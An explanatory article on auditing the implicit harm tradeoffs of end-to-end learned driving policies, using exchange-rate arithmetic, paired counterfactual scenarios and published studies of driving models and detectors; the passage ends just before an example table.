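# Auditing the value tradeoffs of learned policies that contain no ethical rules

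## How a learned policy trades off harms without being given a rule

Auditing the value tradeoffs of a learned policy means measuring, from the outside, how much of one harm the policy accepts to avoid another. A driving network that keeps close to a cyclist to stay clear of oncoming cars shifts risk from its passengers to the cyclist. A language model that ranks patients for a nurse puts one person's need ahead of another's. Even if the engineers never wrote down how much each harm counts, the system's behaviour implies relative weights, which an auditor can try to estimate.

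A *policy* maps what a system observes to an action, or to probabilities of possible actions. The term comes from reinforcement learning, the branch of machine learning in which a system learns from numerical rewards. A language model's policy maps the text so far to probabilities for the next fragment of text. Under this definition, a policy can be a page of rules or several billion numbers.

An *end-to-end learned system* is trained as a whole, from inputs to actions, with no hand-written decision rule in between. Older self-driving software split the work into perception, prediction, planning and control, and programmers wrote much of the planning stage by hand. In an end-to-end system, a neural network takes in camera images and outputs a planned path. Training software compares that path with a desired one, calculates how much each of the network's parameters contributed to the difference,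 and adjusts them all slightly, including those in the layers that process the sensor data. The network may still have distinct parts. Waymo's Dragomir Anguelov, quoted in Understanding AI's *Waymo and Tesla's self-driving systems are more similar than people think*, points out that "end-to-end" describes a training strategy, not an architecture. The survey *Planning-Oriented End-to-End Autonomous Driving* (Guan, Liu and colleagues, 2026) likewise counts a system as end-to-end when its learned parts all serve the final driving action.

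No one enters a statement about cyclists at any point in this process. An auditor who inspects the finished system finds unlabeled parameters and no explicit rule that weighs a cyclist's injury against a passenger's. Some research planners have written ethical weights, which an audit can start by reading. In other systems, the weights exist only in the system's behavior. *Social Impact*, a chapter of the AI textbook at artint.info, says that a designer must decide "explicitly or implicitly" what an agent does when every option is bad. End-to-end training makes most of those decisions implicit.

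### The shift to end-to-end driving

Neural networks steered experimental vehicles long before modern deep learning, but the large commercial shift to them is recent. In 2023 Elon Musk demonstrated version 12 of Tesla's Full Self-Driving software (FSD), which drives under human supervision. Musk said that version 11 had an explicit instruction for roundabouts and over 300,000 lines of C++, and that version 12 had "basically none of that" (InsideEVs). Electrek's *Tesla finally releases FSD v12, its last hope for self-driving* quotes release notes that describe a single network for city streets, trained on millions of video clips. Highway driving followed at the end of September 2024 (Fortune, 2025).

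Tesla's head of AI, Ashok Elluswamy, told a conference in 2025 that the older modular code was easier to debug, but "codifying human values was really difficult". One of Elluswamy's examples was a large puddle, which the car can drive through or avoid by briefly crossing into an empty oncoming lane. *A Debate About the Soul of Autonomous Driving*, by qwagrox, reproduces a passage in which Elluswamy wrote that programmers cannot easily write such a tradeoff down, while a person looking at the scene finds it straightforward.

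The British company Wayve also trains one network for the whole driving task. A model trained end to end also drives Waymo's commercial fleet, though it has three large components instead of one, as Understanding AI reported in late 2025. Waymo's reputation for hand-written rules is therefore out of date, but it does keep a separate check on the model. Waymo's *Demonstrably Safe AI for Autonomous Driving* (2025) describes a generative model that proposes trajectories and an onboard layer that verifies them. Waymo (2026) called this layer non-negotiable and warned that pure end-to-end systems "run the risk of black box failures". Its vice president of onboard software made the same complaint about competitors in Axios' *Waymo says there's no AI shortcut to self-driving* (2026). Waymo has a commercial interest in that argument, but not all of its rivals rely on pure end-to-end systems either.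 Nikkei Business' *E2E自動運転サミット2026 イベントリポート* (2026), a sponsored account of an industry summit, describes an in-car design from Nvidia that runs a classical planner beside a learned one and uses an arbitration layer to choose between their trajectories.

By 2026, learned planning had replaced hand-written planning at the centre of the leading systems, though several designs kept separate checks on it. An audit therefore has to test the vehicle as a whole, because a check can reject what the network proposes. At Waymo the check is itself an AI system, so reading its code would not be enough to determine what it will reject.

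### The tradeoff as a slope

Suppose each action available to a car has an expected number of cyclist injuries, C, and an expected number of occupant injuries, O. On a graph of these actions with C on the horizontal axis and O on the vertical axis, the lower-left edge holds the actions for which one harm can fall only if the other rises. A policy that minimises the weighted total w_C × C + w_O × O picks the point on that edge where the slope equals −w_C / w_O. This slope is the *implicit tradeoff*, the rate at which the policy's chosen action exchanges one expected harm for the other, whether or not anyone chose that rate. The same tradeoff can be written as an *exchange rate*, here w_O / w_C, which is the number of expected cyclist injuries the policy trades for one fewer expected occupant injury.

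With only two actions to choose from, an auditor gets a bound instead of an exact slope. In the following example all the numbers are invented. A car is about to overtake a cyclist and could move 0.2 m further away. Over a million such passes, moving would prevent 3 cyclist injuries and add 1 occupant injury, because the car would be nearer to oncoming traffic. The car stays put. If it minimises weighted harm, then the harm it avoids by staying must count for at least as much as the harm it allows:

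w_O × 1 ≥ w_C × 3

The policy therefore weights an occupant injury at least 3 times as heavily as a cyclist injury. If the car had moved, the ratio would be at most 3. A second road can narrow the range. If moving the same 0.2 m there would prevent 5 cyclist injuries for each occupant injury it caused, and the car does move, the ratio is between 3 and 5, provided that the weights are the same on both roads.

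The inference holds only if the system's own risk estimates are right and nothing else influences the choice. Either condition can fail without any visible sign. If the network's internal estimate is that moving would save half a cyclist injury per million passes instead of 3, a policy with equal weights would also stay put, because moving causes 1 injury. The same happens if training gave the network a pull towards the centre of its lane that counts for more than two injuries per million passes. The 1 injury that moving causes, plus the pull, would then outweigh the 3 injuries it prevents.

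### Are such tradeoffs too rare to matter?

Much of the public argument about self-driving ethics has concerned trolley dilemmas. These are named after Philippa Foot's case, in which the driver of a runaway trolley can let it kill five workers or steer it onto a track where it will kill one. In the automotive version, a car must kill either five pedestrians or its own passenger. Keeling (2019), in *Why Trolley Problems Matter for the Ethics of Automated Vehicles*, defines such cases by four features: the car has two possible actions, the consequences of each are known in advance, each distributes benefits and burdens over at least two parties, and neither can satisfy every party.

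Critics reply that cars will hardly ever meet a situation like that. The philosopher Johannes Himmelreich, whom Keeling answers, adds that a car moving slowly enough to choose can usually avoid the dilemma, while one moving too fast to avoid it probably lacks the control to choose. Roff (2018), in *The folly of trolleys*, objects to both the rarity of the cases and their structure. On Roff's account, a self-driving car uses something like a partially observed Markov decision process, a mathematical model in which the system sees only part of its surroundings, assigns probabilities to the rest, and picks each action for its expected long-run reward. The car makes a long sequence of choices under uncertainty, whereas the trolley driver makes a single choice whose results are known. To train the car to respond correctly, engineers would first have to decide which response is correct, then run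 hundreds or thousands of practice episodes.

Keeling concedes part of this. Some writers have proposed algorithms that take a trolley case as input and return the permitted action, and Keeling accepts that these algorithms presuppose knowledge that cars lack and a rule-based design that engineers no longer use. Keeling defends only the narrower claim that trolley cases help to identify which properties of an action matter morally, much as the ideal gas law helps to describe real gases although no gas is ideal. On this view, risk adds the problem of how to combine outcomes, but an engineer must still decide what is valuable before computing expected value.

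Ordinary driving gives an auditor a more useful reply. As Roff notes, people trade off values all the time, and engineers build such tradeoffs into a car's objectives. Braking harder near a crossing protects a pedestrian who might step out, but raises the chance of a rear-end collision. Driving faster shortens the trip but makes a crash more severe. Waiting for a larger gap at a junction makes the turn safer but delays everyone behind. Giving one person more room can put another at greater risk. The example in Horasis' *The ethics of autonomous driving* is whether a car should drive closer to a lone cyclist to lower its risk of hitting a car with four occupants. Elluswamy has made the same point for Tesla, writing that "self-driving cars are constantly subject to mini-trolley problems" in a post quoted in Teslarati's *Tesla VP explains why end-to-end AI is the future of self-driving*.

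Almost every pass in the invented example above ends with nobody hurt, so no single pass amounts to a dilemma. Over 100 million passes, though, a fleet that stayed put would cause 300 more cyclist injuries and 100 fewer occupant injuries. The rarity of trolley cases is a good reason not to build an audit around them, but ordinary passes still involve a tradeoff that can be audited. A network trained on ordinary traffic has also seen almost no forced choices between two deaths, so its response to a staged one may be close to arbitrary, while its choice of clearance reflects a great deal of training.

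### Where the weights come from

Most end-to-end driving systems learn at least partly by imitation, and they copy whatever tradeoffs the drivers made. Elluswamy considers this a strength because the system learns human values from human data. In the demonstration of version 12, the car slowed for a stop sign, rolled over the painted line and drove on. Elluswamy remarked that only 0.5 percent of human drivers actually stop, InsideEVs reported. Drivers who don't stop save a second or two at some small risk to anyone crossing, and a system that copies them makes the same tradeoff. Imitation also copies the action without the reason for it. qwagrox suggests that a network might learn to steer around dark, reflective patches in an image, and would then swerve for a sheet of black plastic just as it would for a puddle.

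*Reward terms.* A reward function is a numerical score that a policy learns to maximise, and it can contain an exchange rate that its author never worked out. Knox, Allievi and colleagues (2021), in *Reward (Mis)design for Autonomous Driving*, worked it out for published research. They compared a trip that succeeds, a car that stays parked, and a trip that ends in a crash halfway. For each reward function they solved for the probability of success, p, at which driving and staying parked score the same:

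score(parked) = p × score(success) + (1 − p) × score(crash)

Suppose parking scores 0, a successful trip +100 and a crash −900. Driving and parking then have the same expected score when the probability of success, p, is 0.9, which means nine completed trips for every crash. If crashes happen halfway along a 10 km route on average, that is one crash every 95 km. The reward function therefore gives driving a higher expected score than parking for any car that averages more than 95 km between crashes.

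Of the nine reward functions that permitted the calculation, seven ranked a guaranteed crash above staying parked. None required safer driving than a rough estimate for a drunk American aged 16 or 17, and a car could crash 2,000 times as often as that teenager and still be acceptable under the strictest one. The reward functions came from research projects from 2020 and earlier, one of them set in a racing game, and the figures don't describe cars on the road today. All eight teams that told Knox and colleagues about their process had adjusted their rewards by trial and error until the trained policy looked satisfactory. A heavy crash penalty can teach a policy early in training never to move, which gives designers a reason to keep the penalty small.

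Terms that designers add as hints have side effects too. Some of the reward functions gave the car extra reward for staying near the centre of its lane, which could keep it close to a cyclist. A harm that the reward function omits gets a weight of zero. Knox and colleagues, borrowing a phrase from earlier work, write that such an omission "implicitly expresses indifference".

Developers of language models ask people to compare answers and then train the model towards the preferred ones. Guan and colleagues list rater preference as one of the training signals for driving too. How the trained policy weighs harms depends on who the raters are and what they can see. A rater inside the car, for example, notices a hard stop more readily than a narrow gap between the car and a bicycle.

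Training labels define what counts as a good output for a network. *A Survey on End-to-End Autonomous Driving Training* (Xu, Cui and colleagues, 2026) describes annotation as the step that assigns "value and meaning" to a scenario. In driving, the label is often the path that a human driver took, and the error is the distance from that path. This error is symmetric, so a plan 0.2 m closer to a cyclist than the human's path receives the same penalty as a plan 0.2 m further away, although their expected harms differ.

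Dangerous events are rare, so recorded driving contains few of them, and Xu and colleagues count this among the structural limits of imitation. Some developers compensate by giving extra weight to scenarios that are risky or unusual, or that the model is uncertain about. Whoever chooses those weights is also making an ethical choice, probably without thinking of it as one. Road users who seldom appear in the recordings may get small safety margins because the network has had few chances to learn better ones.

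A system cannot protect a person it fails to detect. The philosopher Peter Singer notes in The Wall Street Journal's *How Will Self Driving Cars Learn to Make Life and Death Choices* (2024) that biased training data and the way cameras register images make some AI systems less reliable at detecting dark-skinned pedestrians. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that a planner treats all pedestrians alike and slows in proportion to the probability that a shape ahead is a person. If it assigns a probability of 0.9 to one pedestrian and 0.6 to another, it will slow two thirds as much for the second. From outside, this looks the same as placing a lower weight on the second pedestrian's life, and behaviour alone rarely shows whether the cause is the policy's values or a perception error.

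### Three claims an audit may make

Many different causes can produce the same behavior, so an auditor who reports that "the car values occupants three times as much as cyclists" could mean any of three things, each requiring different evidence.

The most modest claim is about effects: compared with moving over, staying put causes 3 more cyclist injuries and 1 fewer occupant injury per million passes. To support it, an auditor needs a sound estimate of how each action affects the people on the road, but no assumptions about the network. The claim holds whether the policy's behavior came from a copied habit, a badly chosen label or a blind spot in the camera, and it may be enough for a regulator or an injured cyclist.

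A claim about description is the stronger claim that a particular weighting summarises the policy's choices. One pass cannot support this, because many weightings fit a single choice. The auditor has to fit the weighting to some situations and then check whether it predicts what the car does in others, such as at different speeds or with a pedestrian in place of the cyclist. If the ratio is 3 on one street and one half on the next, no single exchange rate describes the policy, even though both measurements are correct.

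The strongest claim is that the network internally represents the relative weight of the two injuries, and that altering this representation would alter the driving. External tests cannot establish this, because a network that copies the clearances human drivers leave could reproduce a three-to-one ratio exactly without containing any estimate of injury. Keeling relies on a similar distinction from moral philosophy, between a criterion that explains which acts are right and a procedure for deciding what to do. A utilitarian formula can correctly rank the acts of a person who never calculates with it. In the same way, a weighting can fit a car's choices even if the car's software never computes it.

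Public statements often conflate claims about what a policy represents with claims about its effects. In the post that Teslarati reports, Elluswamy says that robots trained on human data "learn values", which, read literally, is a claim about representation. But the puddle example shows a car making a sensible choice on one road, which is evidence about effects.

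## Testing with pairs of scenarios that differ in one respect

To learn how a pedestrian affects a policy, an auditor needs to compare what the policy does with and without the pedestrian when nothing else has changed. Recorded driving rarely allows that comparison, because busy pavements go with lower speeds, different roads and different times of day. The auditor can instead build a *counterfactual pair*, two scenarios that are identical except for one factor changed on purpose. If the policy acts differently in the two, the cause is either that factor or a flaw in the pair.

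### The procedure

1. Pick a factor, such as the presence of a pedestrian, the pedestrian's age, or the distance to the car behind.
2. Build the pair. With camera images this means painting an object in or out. In a simulator it means changing one parameter and running the scene again.
3. Verify the edit with something other than the policy under test. A separate object detector should find the pedestrian in the original and miss them in the edited copy, and human reviewers can look for damage elsewhere in the picture.
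4. Run the same policy on both versions without retraining it. Keep every other input fixed, including the route and the record of recent speeds. If the policy draws random numbers, give both runs the same ones, or repeat each run many times.
5. Measure the change in action with its sign. A plan that shifts half a metre away from a pedestrian and one that shifts half a metre closer differ from the original by the same amount, and only the sign separates them.
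6. Compare that change with the effect of a *nuisance edit*, a change that should leave the right action as it was. If repainting a parked car moves the plan by 0.4 m and removing a pedestrian moves it by 0.3 m, the auditor has little reason to think the policy responds to pedestrians as such.

Gagvani, Namikas and colleagues (2026), in *Mechanistic Interpretability for End-to-End Self-Driving*, built such pairs for their own small planner. They held the route and the car's recent motion fixed and changed only the front camera image. When they turned a green traffic light red, the plan changed from driving on to a full stop. When they added a stop sign, the planned path became shorter. They chose these two cases as illustrations, so the cases show that a learned planner can respond to a single edited object, but not how often it does.

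### From sensitivity to an exchange rate

A pair of scenarios, one with a pedestrian and one without, can show that the pedestrian affects the policy's action. To find out how much, the auditor has to make the policy choose between two harms and increase one of them until the action changes. The combination of harms at which it changes is the *indifference point*.

In an invented example, a car approaches a pedestrian who may step off the kerb, and another car follows close behind. The auditor fixes the gap to the follower so that braking brings a 20% chance of a rear-end collision. The auditor then moves the pedestrian towards the kerb in small steps, which raises the chance of hitting them if the car doesn't brake. Just below 4% the car drives on, and from 4% it brakes. At the switch, the two weighted harms are equal:

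w_P × 0.04 = w_R × 0.20, so w_P / w_R = 5

The policy accepts five rear-end collisions to avoid one collision with a pedestrian. This rate counts collisions rather than injuries. If hitting a pedestrian is five times as likely to injure someone as a rear-end collision, a 5 to 1 rate means the policy gives every injury the same weight.

The auditor cannot tell from a single indifference point whether the rate is constant, so they repeat the test with the follower nearer or further away. The table gives invented results for three policies, listing the pedestrian risk at which each starts to brake and, in brackets, the implied weight.

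| Chance of a rear-end collision if the car brakes | Policy A | Policy B | Policy C |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 1% (5 to 1) | 1% (5 to 1) | 4% (1.25 to 1) |
| 20% | 4% (5 to 1) | 4% (5 to 1) | 4% (5 to 1) |
| 40% | 8% (5 to 1) | 16% (2.5 to 1) | 4% (10 to 1) |

An auditor who tested only the middle row would report the same rate, 5 to 1, for all three policies. Only Policy A has a constant rate. Policy B's rate halves when a rear-end collision becomes likely, so it has to be described by a curve. Policy C brakes whenever the pedestrian risk reaches 4%, whatever is behind the car, so it makes no tradeoff between the two harms. Its apparent 5 to 1 comes from the gap the auditor happened to choose. Policies like C exist; for example, the planner that Gagvani and colleagues built cannot detect a car behind it, because it receives only one forward camera image, the car's own motion and the route.

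Policies with some randomness shift gradually from one choice to the other as the mix of harms changes, as language models do when they answer such questions in words. The indifference point is then the mix at which the policy brakes half the time.

### Six driving policies and a missing pedestrian

In *Beyond the Leaderboard*, Yang, Huang and colleagues (2026) ran a paired test called the Check-Up on six publicly released driving policies. LTF, DiffusionDrive and DiffusionDriveV2 are planners that learned from recorded driving. SimLingo, AutoVLA and Nvidia's Alpamayo 1.5 are *vision-language-action models*, which take images and text and output physical actions, often with written reasoning. The test did not include the networks used in Tesla's or Waymo's cars.

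The researchers took recorded frames with a pedestrian near the car's path and made two edited copies of each. For the first copy, software cut out the pedestrian and filled the hole with background. DiffusionDriveV2 also reads lidar, which measures distances with laser pulses, so for that policy they deleted the laser points on the pedestrian too. For the second copy, the nuisance edit kept the pedestrian but made the frame darker, bluer and noisier to resemble night.

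A separate detector found the pedestrian in 100% of the original images, 8.5% of the images with the pedestrian removed, and 89.9% of the darkened copies. To measure how much the filling-in itself disturbed the policies, the researchers pasted similar patches onto empty road. These patches had 5 to 17% of the effect of removing a pedestrian.

Each policy outputs the positions it plans to occupy over the next 2.5 seconds. The study measures the difference between two plans, X and Y, as the average distance between them:

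D(X, Y) = mean of ‖X_t − Y_t‖ over t = 0, 0.1, …, 2.5 seconds

F = D(original plan, plan with the pedestrian removed)

I = D(original plan, plan with the lighting changed)

The researchers call F the faithfulness displacement and I the interference displacement. For a policy that responds to the pedestrian and ignores the lighting, F is much larger than I. Since F gives the size of the displacement but not its direction, they also computed how much more clearance the plan left when the pedestrian was visible, using the path the pedestrian actually walked. They counted a response as genuine avoidance only if F was at least 0.5 m, the clearance grew by at least 0.5 m, and F exceeded I.

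The six policies produced 1,476 cases on 246 scenes from Singapore, and 35 met the definition. That count is hard to interpret because the recorded car was standing still in most of the scenes, where a plan to stay put is usually correct. The researchers therefore reran every scene with the policy's speed input set to 4 and then 8 metres per second. They kept only the cases in which the plan made without the pedestrian came within 1 m of where the pedestrian would be, which left 787 of 4,428. The policy avoided the pedestrian in 15 of those (1.9%).

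The definition was loose enough to catch real responses. The researchers had no darkened images for the added speeds, so they dropped the requirement that F exceed I. The half-metre thresholds made little difference, since no policy's median clearance changed by more than 3 cm, or its median planned distance by more than 8 cm.

When plans moved, they often moved the wrong way. Of 121 clear shifts, 43 increased the clearance and 42 reduced it. SimLingo's plans moved towards the pedestrian 32 times and away 13 times. DiffusionDrive reacted in few scenes but mostly in the right direction, with a median gain of 2.16 m.

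A second set of frames, from Boston and Singapore, gave each policy a profile:

| Policy | Planned distance, relative to the human driver | Effect of removing the pedestrian ÷ effect of lighting | Collision rate at 8 m/s, pedestrian visible / removed | Change in planned speed in the dark |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DiffusionDrive | 0.50 | 0.23 | 7.6% / 9.2% | +37% |
| LTF | 0.79 | 0.23 | 9.9% / 10.7% | +12% |
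| DiffusionDriveV2 | 0.88 | 0.47 | 3.1% / 6.1% | −8% |
| SimLingo | 2.19 | 0.23 | 40.5% / 36.6% | +16% |
| AutoVLA | 1.01 | 0.44 | 32.1% / 29.8% | −0.3% |
| Alpamayo 1.5 | 1.13 | 0.25 | 11.2% / 11.2% | −2% |

A collision here means that the plan would have hit the pedestrian on their recorded path. The "removed" figure comes from checking the plan made from the edited image against that same path.

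The lighting edit moved every policy's plan at least twice as far as removing the pedestrian did. Three of the policies sped up in the dark, and their plans passed 0.24 to 0.47 m closer to the pedestrian, so their changes can't be defended as the caution of a driver who slows down at night. The darkened image also hid the pedestrian from the detector about one time in ten, which makes it an imperfect nuisance edit. When the researchers used only edits that the detector had verified, the ratios of the pedestrian's effect to the lighting's effect rose to between 0.30 and 0.64, which means lighting still moved the plans more.

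Hiding the pedestrian changed the collision rate by at most 3.9 percentage points, and SimLingo and AutoVLA collided slightly more often when the pedestrian was visible. Yang and colleagues conclude that collision rates vary with how far a policy plans to drive, not with what it perceives. This fits the results for DiffusionDrive and SimLingo, at the two ends of the range. It fits the policies in between less well, because Alpamayo 1.5 plans further than AutoVLA but collides about a third as often, although Alpamayo 1.5 was tested on fewer frames.

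### Why a response has to come first

DiffusionDrive seldom reaches a pedestrian, but this doesn't show that it weights pedestrians heavily, because its plans are half as long as the human driver's whether or not anyone is in the road. An indifference point exists only if the policy's action switches as the risk to the pedestrian rises. A policy that doesn't respond to pedestrians never switches, so any weight calculated for it would reflect only its habitual speed. The weight would be near zero if the policy drives fast and enormous if it crawls.

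Before measuring a weighting, an auditor should show that one exists: the policy should act more protectively with the person in the scene than with the person removed, and this difference should be larger than the change caused by a nuisance edit. The test has to use scenes that require a reaction, as the 787 cases did, because a plan that was already safe need not change when the person is removed.

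On this evidence, none of the six policies would qualify for the second stage, but the study has limits that could make them look less responsive than they are. The test was *open loop*, meaning that the policies planned from recorded frames and never drove. A real car replans several times a second and might brake a moment later. The plans covered only 2.5 seconds, so the study couldn't detect reactions to people further away, though this matters less for the 787 cases where the unaltered plan would have reached the pedestrian within that time. SimLingo was trained to drive entirely in simulation, not on real camera images, but the median response of the other five policies was just as small.

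The added speeds conflict with the images, which came from a car that was mostly standing still. A policy that reads several past frames therefore received a motionless view of the street together with a speed of 8 metres per second. The pedestrians had also walked in front of a stationary car, and some might have waited for a moving one.

The researchers also tested whether the profiles hold in another city. They used 88 Boston frames to make seven predictions in advance about 148 frames from Singapore, where traffic keeps to the left. Four held, including the order of the policies by planned distance and the finding that lighting has a larger effect than the pedestrian. Only 60% of the exact values stayed within their Boston confidence intervals. The researchers estimate that the lighting result needs at most 14 frames, while measuring the response to a hazard can take hundreds.

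### Overtaking a cyclist

If the model does respond, the second stage is possible. *CARE-Drive* (Suryana, Bierenga and colleagues, 2026) tested OpenAI's GPT-4.1, an older model by then, on the choice between overtaking a cyclist and staying behind. The road is narrow, and a double solid line makes overtaking illegal, but most of the experts in an earlier study recommended overtaking. The model received a simulated view from the driver's seat and a written description of the situation.

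With a plain prompt, GPT-4.1 and its two smaller versions never overtook in 30 runs per condition. The researchers then added a list of 13 considerations, including safety, legality, comfort and fairness, which always began with avoiding physical harm. With the list, GPT-4.1 overtook in 20 of 30 runs, and in all 30 when also instructed to reason step by step. The smallest version never overtook with the list alone, but did in 8 runs when also instructed to reason step by step.

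For the main test they kept the list of considerations and a prompt that made the model compare both options. They varied five things: the time to collision with an oncoming car (1.7 to 8.5 seconds), whether a car was following, whether the passenger was in a hurry, how long the car had been behind the cyclist (12 to 24 seconds), and whether the answer had to fit in a few sentences. That gave 120 combinations with 30 runs each. A logistic regression, which models the log-odds of a yes-or-no outcome as a weighted sum, summarised the results:

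log-odds of overtaking = −1.953 + 3.015 T + 1.330 B − 0.872 U − 0.049 W − 4.184 L

T is the time to collision, rescaled so that 1.7 seconds is 0 and 8.5 seconds is 1. B stands for a car behind, U for the passenger's urgency, W for the rescaled waiting time and L for the limit on length.

| Change from the baseline | Odds multiplied by | Predicted chance of overtaking |
|---|---|---|
| None | | 12.4% |
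| Time to collision raised to 8.5 s | 20.4 | 74.3% |
| Car behind | 3.8 | 34.9% |
| Passenger in a hurry | 0.42 | 5.6% |
| Longest wait behind the cyclist | 0.95 (not significant) | 11.9% |
| Answer limited to a few sentences | 0.015 | 0.2% |

The coefficients also give indifference points, where the log-odds are zero and the chance is 50%. With no other factor present, T must equal 1.953 / 3.015 = 0.65, which is 6.1 seconds. With a car behind, T falls to (1.953 − 1.330) / 3.015 = 0.21, or 3.1 seconds. In the fitted equation, one waiting driver therefore reduces the required margin to the oncoming car by 3 seconds. A passenger in a hurry raises it to 8.1 seconds. This surprised the researchers, because time pressure tends to make human drivers bolder. To turn these seconds into an exchange rate between harms, an auditor would still need to know the risk of a crash at each margin.

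The equation does not show that, after 18 or 24 seconds behind the cyclist, the overtaking rate levelled off at longer margins and in some conditions fell again. Where the rate rises and then falls, the model can have two indifference points or none.

The limit on length is the bigger problem because asking for a short answer changed the decision more than the whole range of times to collision did, though it has nothing to do with whether the road is clear. If the limit is treated as a nuisance edit, the model fails the test in the same way as it did with the darkened images. The limit isn't entirely irrelevant, since it also cuts the written reasoning that precedes the decision, but then the 3-second figure describes GPT-4.1 under one particular prompt. The researchers also chose that prompt partly because its answers agreed with the experts who favoured overtaking, which pushes up the overall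 rate.

### Telling a planning difference from a detection difference

If a paired test replaces an adult at the kerb with a child and the car slows less, the car may have failed to detect the child rather than given the child's safety less weight. The remedies differ, so an auditor needs to tell the two apart.

Missed detections can have a large effect, as separate tests of pedestrian detectors show. In *Bias Behind the Wheel*, Li, Chen and colleagues (2023) ran eight detectors on 8,311 street images and labelled the people in them by apparent age and gender. On average, the detectors missed 43.89% of children and 23.75% of adults. At night they missed 63.20% of children and 37.72% of adults.

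The average detection gap between light-skinned and dark-skinned people was only 0.44 percentage points. Three of the eight detectors had a significant gap, and all three missed light-skinned people more often. These results don't support Peter Singer's warning about dark-skinned pedestrians, but the test used one American dataset with 789 dark-skinned people.

These figures describe detectors from 2023 and earlier and should not be applied to a car on sale in 2026. A later paper, *Beyond Overall Accuracy* (2025), also analyses fairness in pedestrian detection by pose and by how much of the body is hidden. The older figures can still illustrate the arithmetic. A planner that slowed for every person its detector found, and for nobody else, would slow for 76% of adults and 56% of children, a gap of 20 points even though it weighted adults and children equally. If an auditor instead observed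 the car slowing for 70% of adults and 40% of children, dividing by the detection rates would give 92% of detected adults and 71% of detected children, so part of the gap would come from the planning.

The calculation is rough because a detector that misses someone in one image may find them in the next as the car gets closer. A better test is to repeat the pair of scenarios at shorter distances and in better light until the detector finds the adult and the child equally often. If the car still slows less for the child, missed detections can't explain the difference.

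End-to-end networks may have no detector output to check, but researchers can test whether the image encoder reacts to an edit. In *SparseWAM*, Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) made 400 pairs for each of four edits: removing the car ahead, inserting a pedestrian, changing day to night, and adding rain. In three general-purpose image encoders, the edits to objects changed the encoding only 0.19 to 0.43 times as much as night and rain did. In a compact encoder they had trained for driving, the ratio was 1.41.

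The low ratios are weaker evidence of blindness to pedestrians than they appear. Night changes every part of an image, while a pedestrian changes only a small part, so an encoder that describes the image patch by patch will register a larger change from night than from a pedestrian, even if it represents the pedestrian perfectly. A high ratio also does not show that the plan responds to the pedestrian, because the study measured only encodings.

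### Flawed pairs

A policy may react to traces of the editing, such as a smudge where the pedestrian used to be. The Check-Up measured this directly with patches on empty road, and any audit that uses edited images can do the same. For SparseWAM, two people inspected every edited image for leftover traces and accidental changes, and 1.82% of the first attempts were rejected. Checking with a detector takes less human work, but the detector has its own biases. The Check-Up used a Faster R-CNN, and the Faster R-CNN that Li and colleagues tested missed 26% of children and 5% of adults. In an audit comparing children with adults, a detector with these error rates would wrongly approve more failed removals of children than of adults.

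If an edited scene could not occur in reality, the policy's response to it is weak evidence of how the policy would drive. A scene with a pedestrian in the middle of a motorway, for example, may be so unlike the training data that the response is arbitrary. Gagvani and colleagues reduced this problem by having a language model write edits that suited each scene, so that pedestrians appeared only where there was a crosswalk. They still warn that imperfect edits may have distorted their results.

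Some factors cannot be changed alone. Children are shorter than adults, and Li and colleagues suggest that their smaller size in the image explains much of the gap in detection between the two. An auditor can swap a child for an adult of the same height, but short adults also walk and stand differently from children. In *CARE-Drive*, the written time to collision varied while the picture stayed the same, so for most of the values the text and the image could not both have been right. The car behind and the hurried passenger existed only in the text.

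Removing a pedestrian from a scene can also leave traces of them in the rest of the recording. If the human driver had already begun to slow for the pedestrian, the recorded speeds in both versions will include that slowing. A policy that relies on recent speed will then plan to slow down even with the pedestrian removed, and the test will understate its response to the pedestrian. This is a real risk because earlier studies that Gagvani and colleagues cite found that planners can score well on recorded driving using only the car's past motion.

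### Recorded frames, simulators and roads

In a *closed-loop* test, the policy drives, and each action changes what it observes next. *Comfortably Stuck* (2026) calls this the more faithful measure of driving quality and notes that for safety reasons it can only be run in simulation. Open-loop tests on recorded frames require few resources and use real images, but according to *Post-Training in End-to-End Autonomous Driving* (2026), they cannot measure how errors build up, how road users interact, or whether a policy recovers from a mistake.

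Open-loop and closed-loop tests often rank policies differently. The survey *Planning-Oriented End-to-End Autonomous Driving* gives structural reasons for this. For example, an open-loop test places the policy only in situations that a human driver got into, and other road users don't react to the policy. *Do Open-Loop Metrics Predict Closed-Loop Driving?* (2026) describes research by Waymo in which open-loop error predicted closed-loop failures among models with the same architecture, but not across different architectures. If the same is true of paired tests, open-loop pairs are more reliable for comparing two versions of one policy than for ranking policies with different architectures.

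Using pairs reduces this problem, because a distortion that affects both scenarios equally cancels out. Pairs don't help when the distortion depends on the action. *DriveE2E* (2025), a benchmark in which the tested car moves freely while other vehicles replay recorded paths, acknowledges that those vehicles don't react to the tested car. If the tested car brakes unexpectedly, a replayed vehicle behind it will drive into it. In the invented example, suppose the 20% chance of a rear-end collision came from such a replay, and a real driver would have failed to brake in time in only 5% of cases. The switch at 4% would then imply a weight of 1.25 to 1 instead of 5 to 1.

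The two runs in a closed-loop pair drift apart, which weakens the comparison. A car that brakes for a pedestrian reaches the next junction later and may meet a different light there, so the rest of the trip can differ for reasons unrelated to the pedestrian. An auditor can reduce this problem by comparing only the first decision after the edit or by averaging over many runs.

The differences between simulation and real roads are harder to remove. Simulated pedestrians may look less realistic than simulated cars. A policy could then respond too weakly to pedestrians but normally to cars, and the measured exchange rate between them would be wrong.

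*SSP* (Feng, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) staged each event three times: as a generated video, in a simulator, and with real vehicles on a closed proving ground. The researchers checked that the road layout, relative motion and order of passing matched, so that any difference in results would come from the medium and not from the event. On a combined score for understanding the scene and planning a path, three vision-language-action models averaged 0.259 on the generated videos, 0.291 in simulation and 0.325 on the proving ground. When another vehicle cut in, however, the models did best in simulation. The evidence is thin because the study covered only two types of event, but it suggests that an auditor cannot correct simulated results by a fixed amount and should repeat at least some of the pairs on a proving ground for each type of event.

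## Measuring who bears the risk in ordinary driving

Paired scenarios show how a policy responds to one factor, but someone has to build each pair. An auditor can also work from ordinary driving. For every plan the car makes, the auditor estimates how much risk the plan places on each person nearby, then adds up those risks by group. This method needs good estimates of how likely each collision is and how badly it would hurt people, but it doesn't need dilemmas or edited images.

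### Adding up risk by group

Suppose the car follows a planned trajectory u. The risk to road user i is the probability of a collision that involves them, p, multiplied by the injury expected from that collision, H. The risk to a group g, such as pedestrians and cyclists, is the sum over its members:

R_i(u) = p_i(u) × H_i(u)

R_g(u) = sum of R_i(u) over every i in g

In an invented example, a car catches up with a cyclist on a narrow road, with a second car behind it and a third approaching. The first car can pass close to the cyclist, pass wide, or wait. Each cell in the table is the number of collisions per million such situations multiplied by the chance that a collision seriously injures the person. Each car holds one person, and hitting the cyclist does not injure the person in the car.

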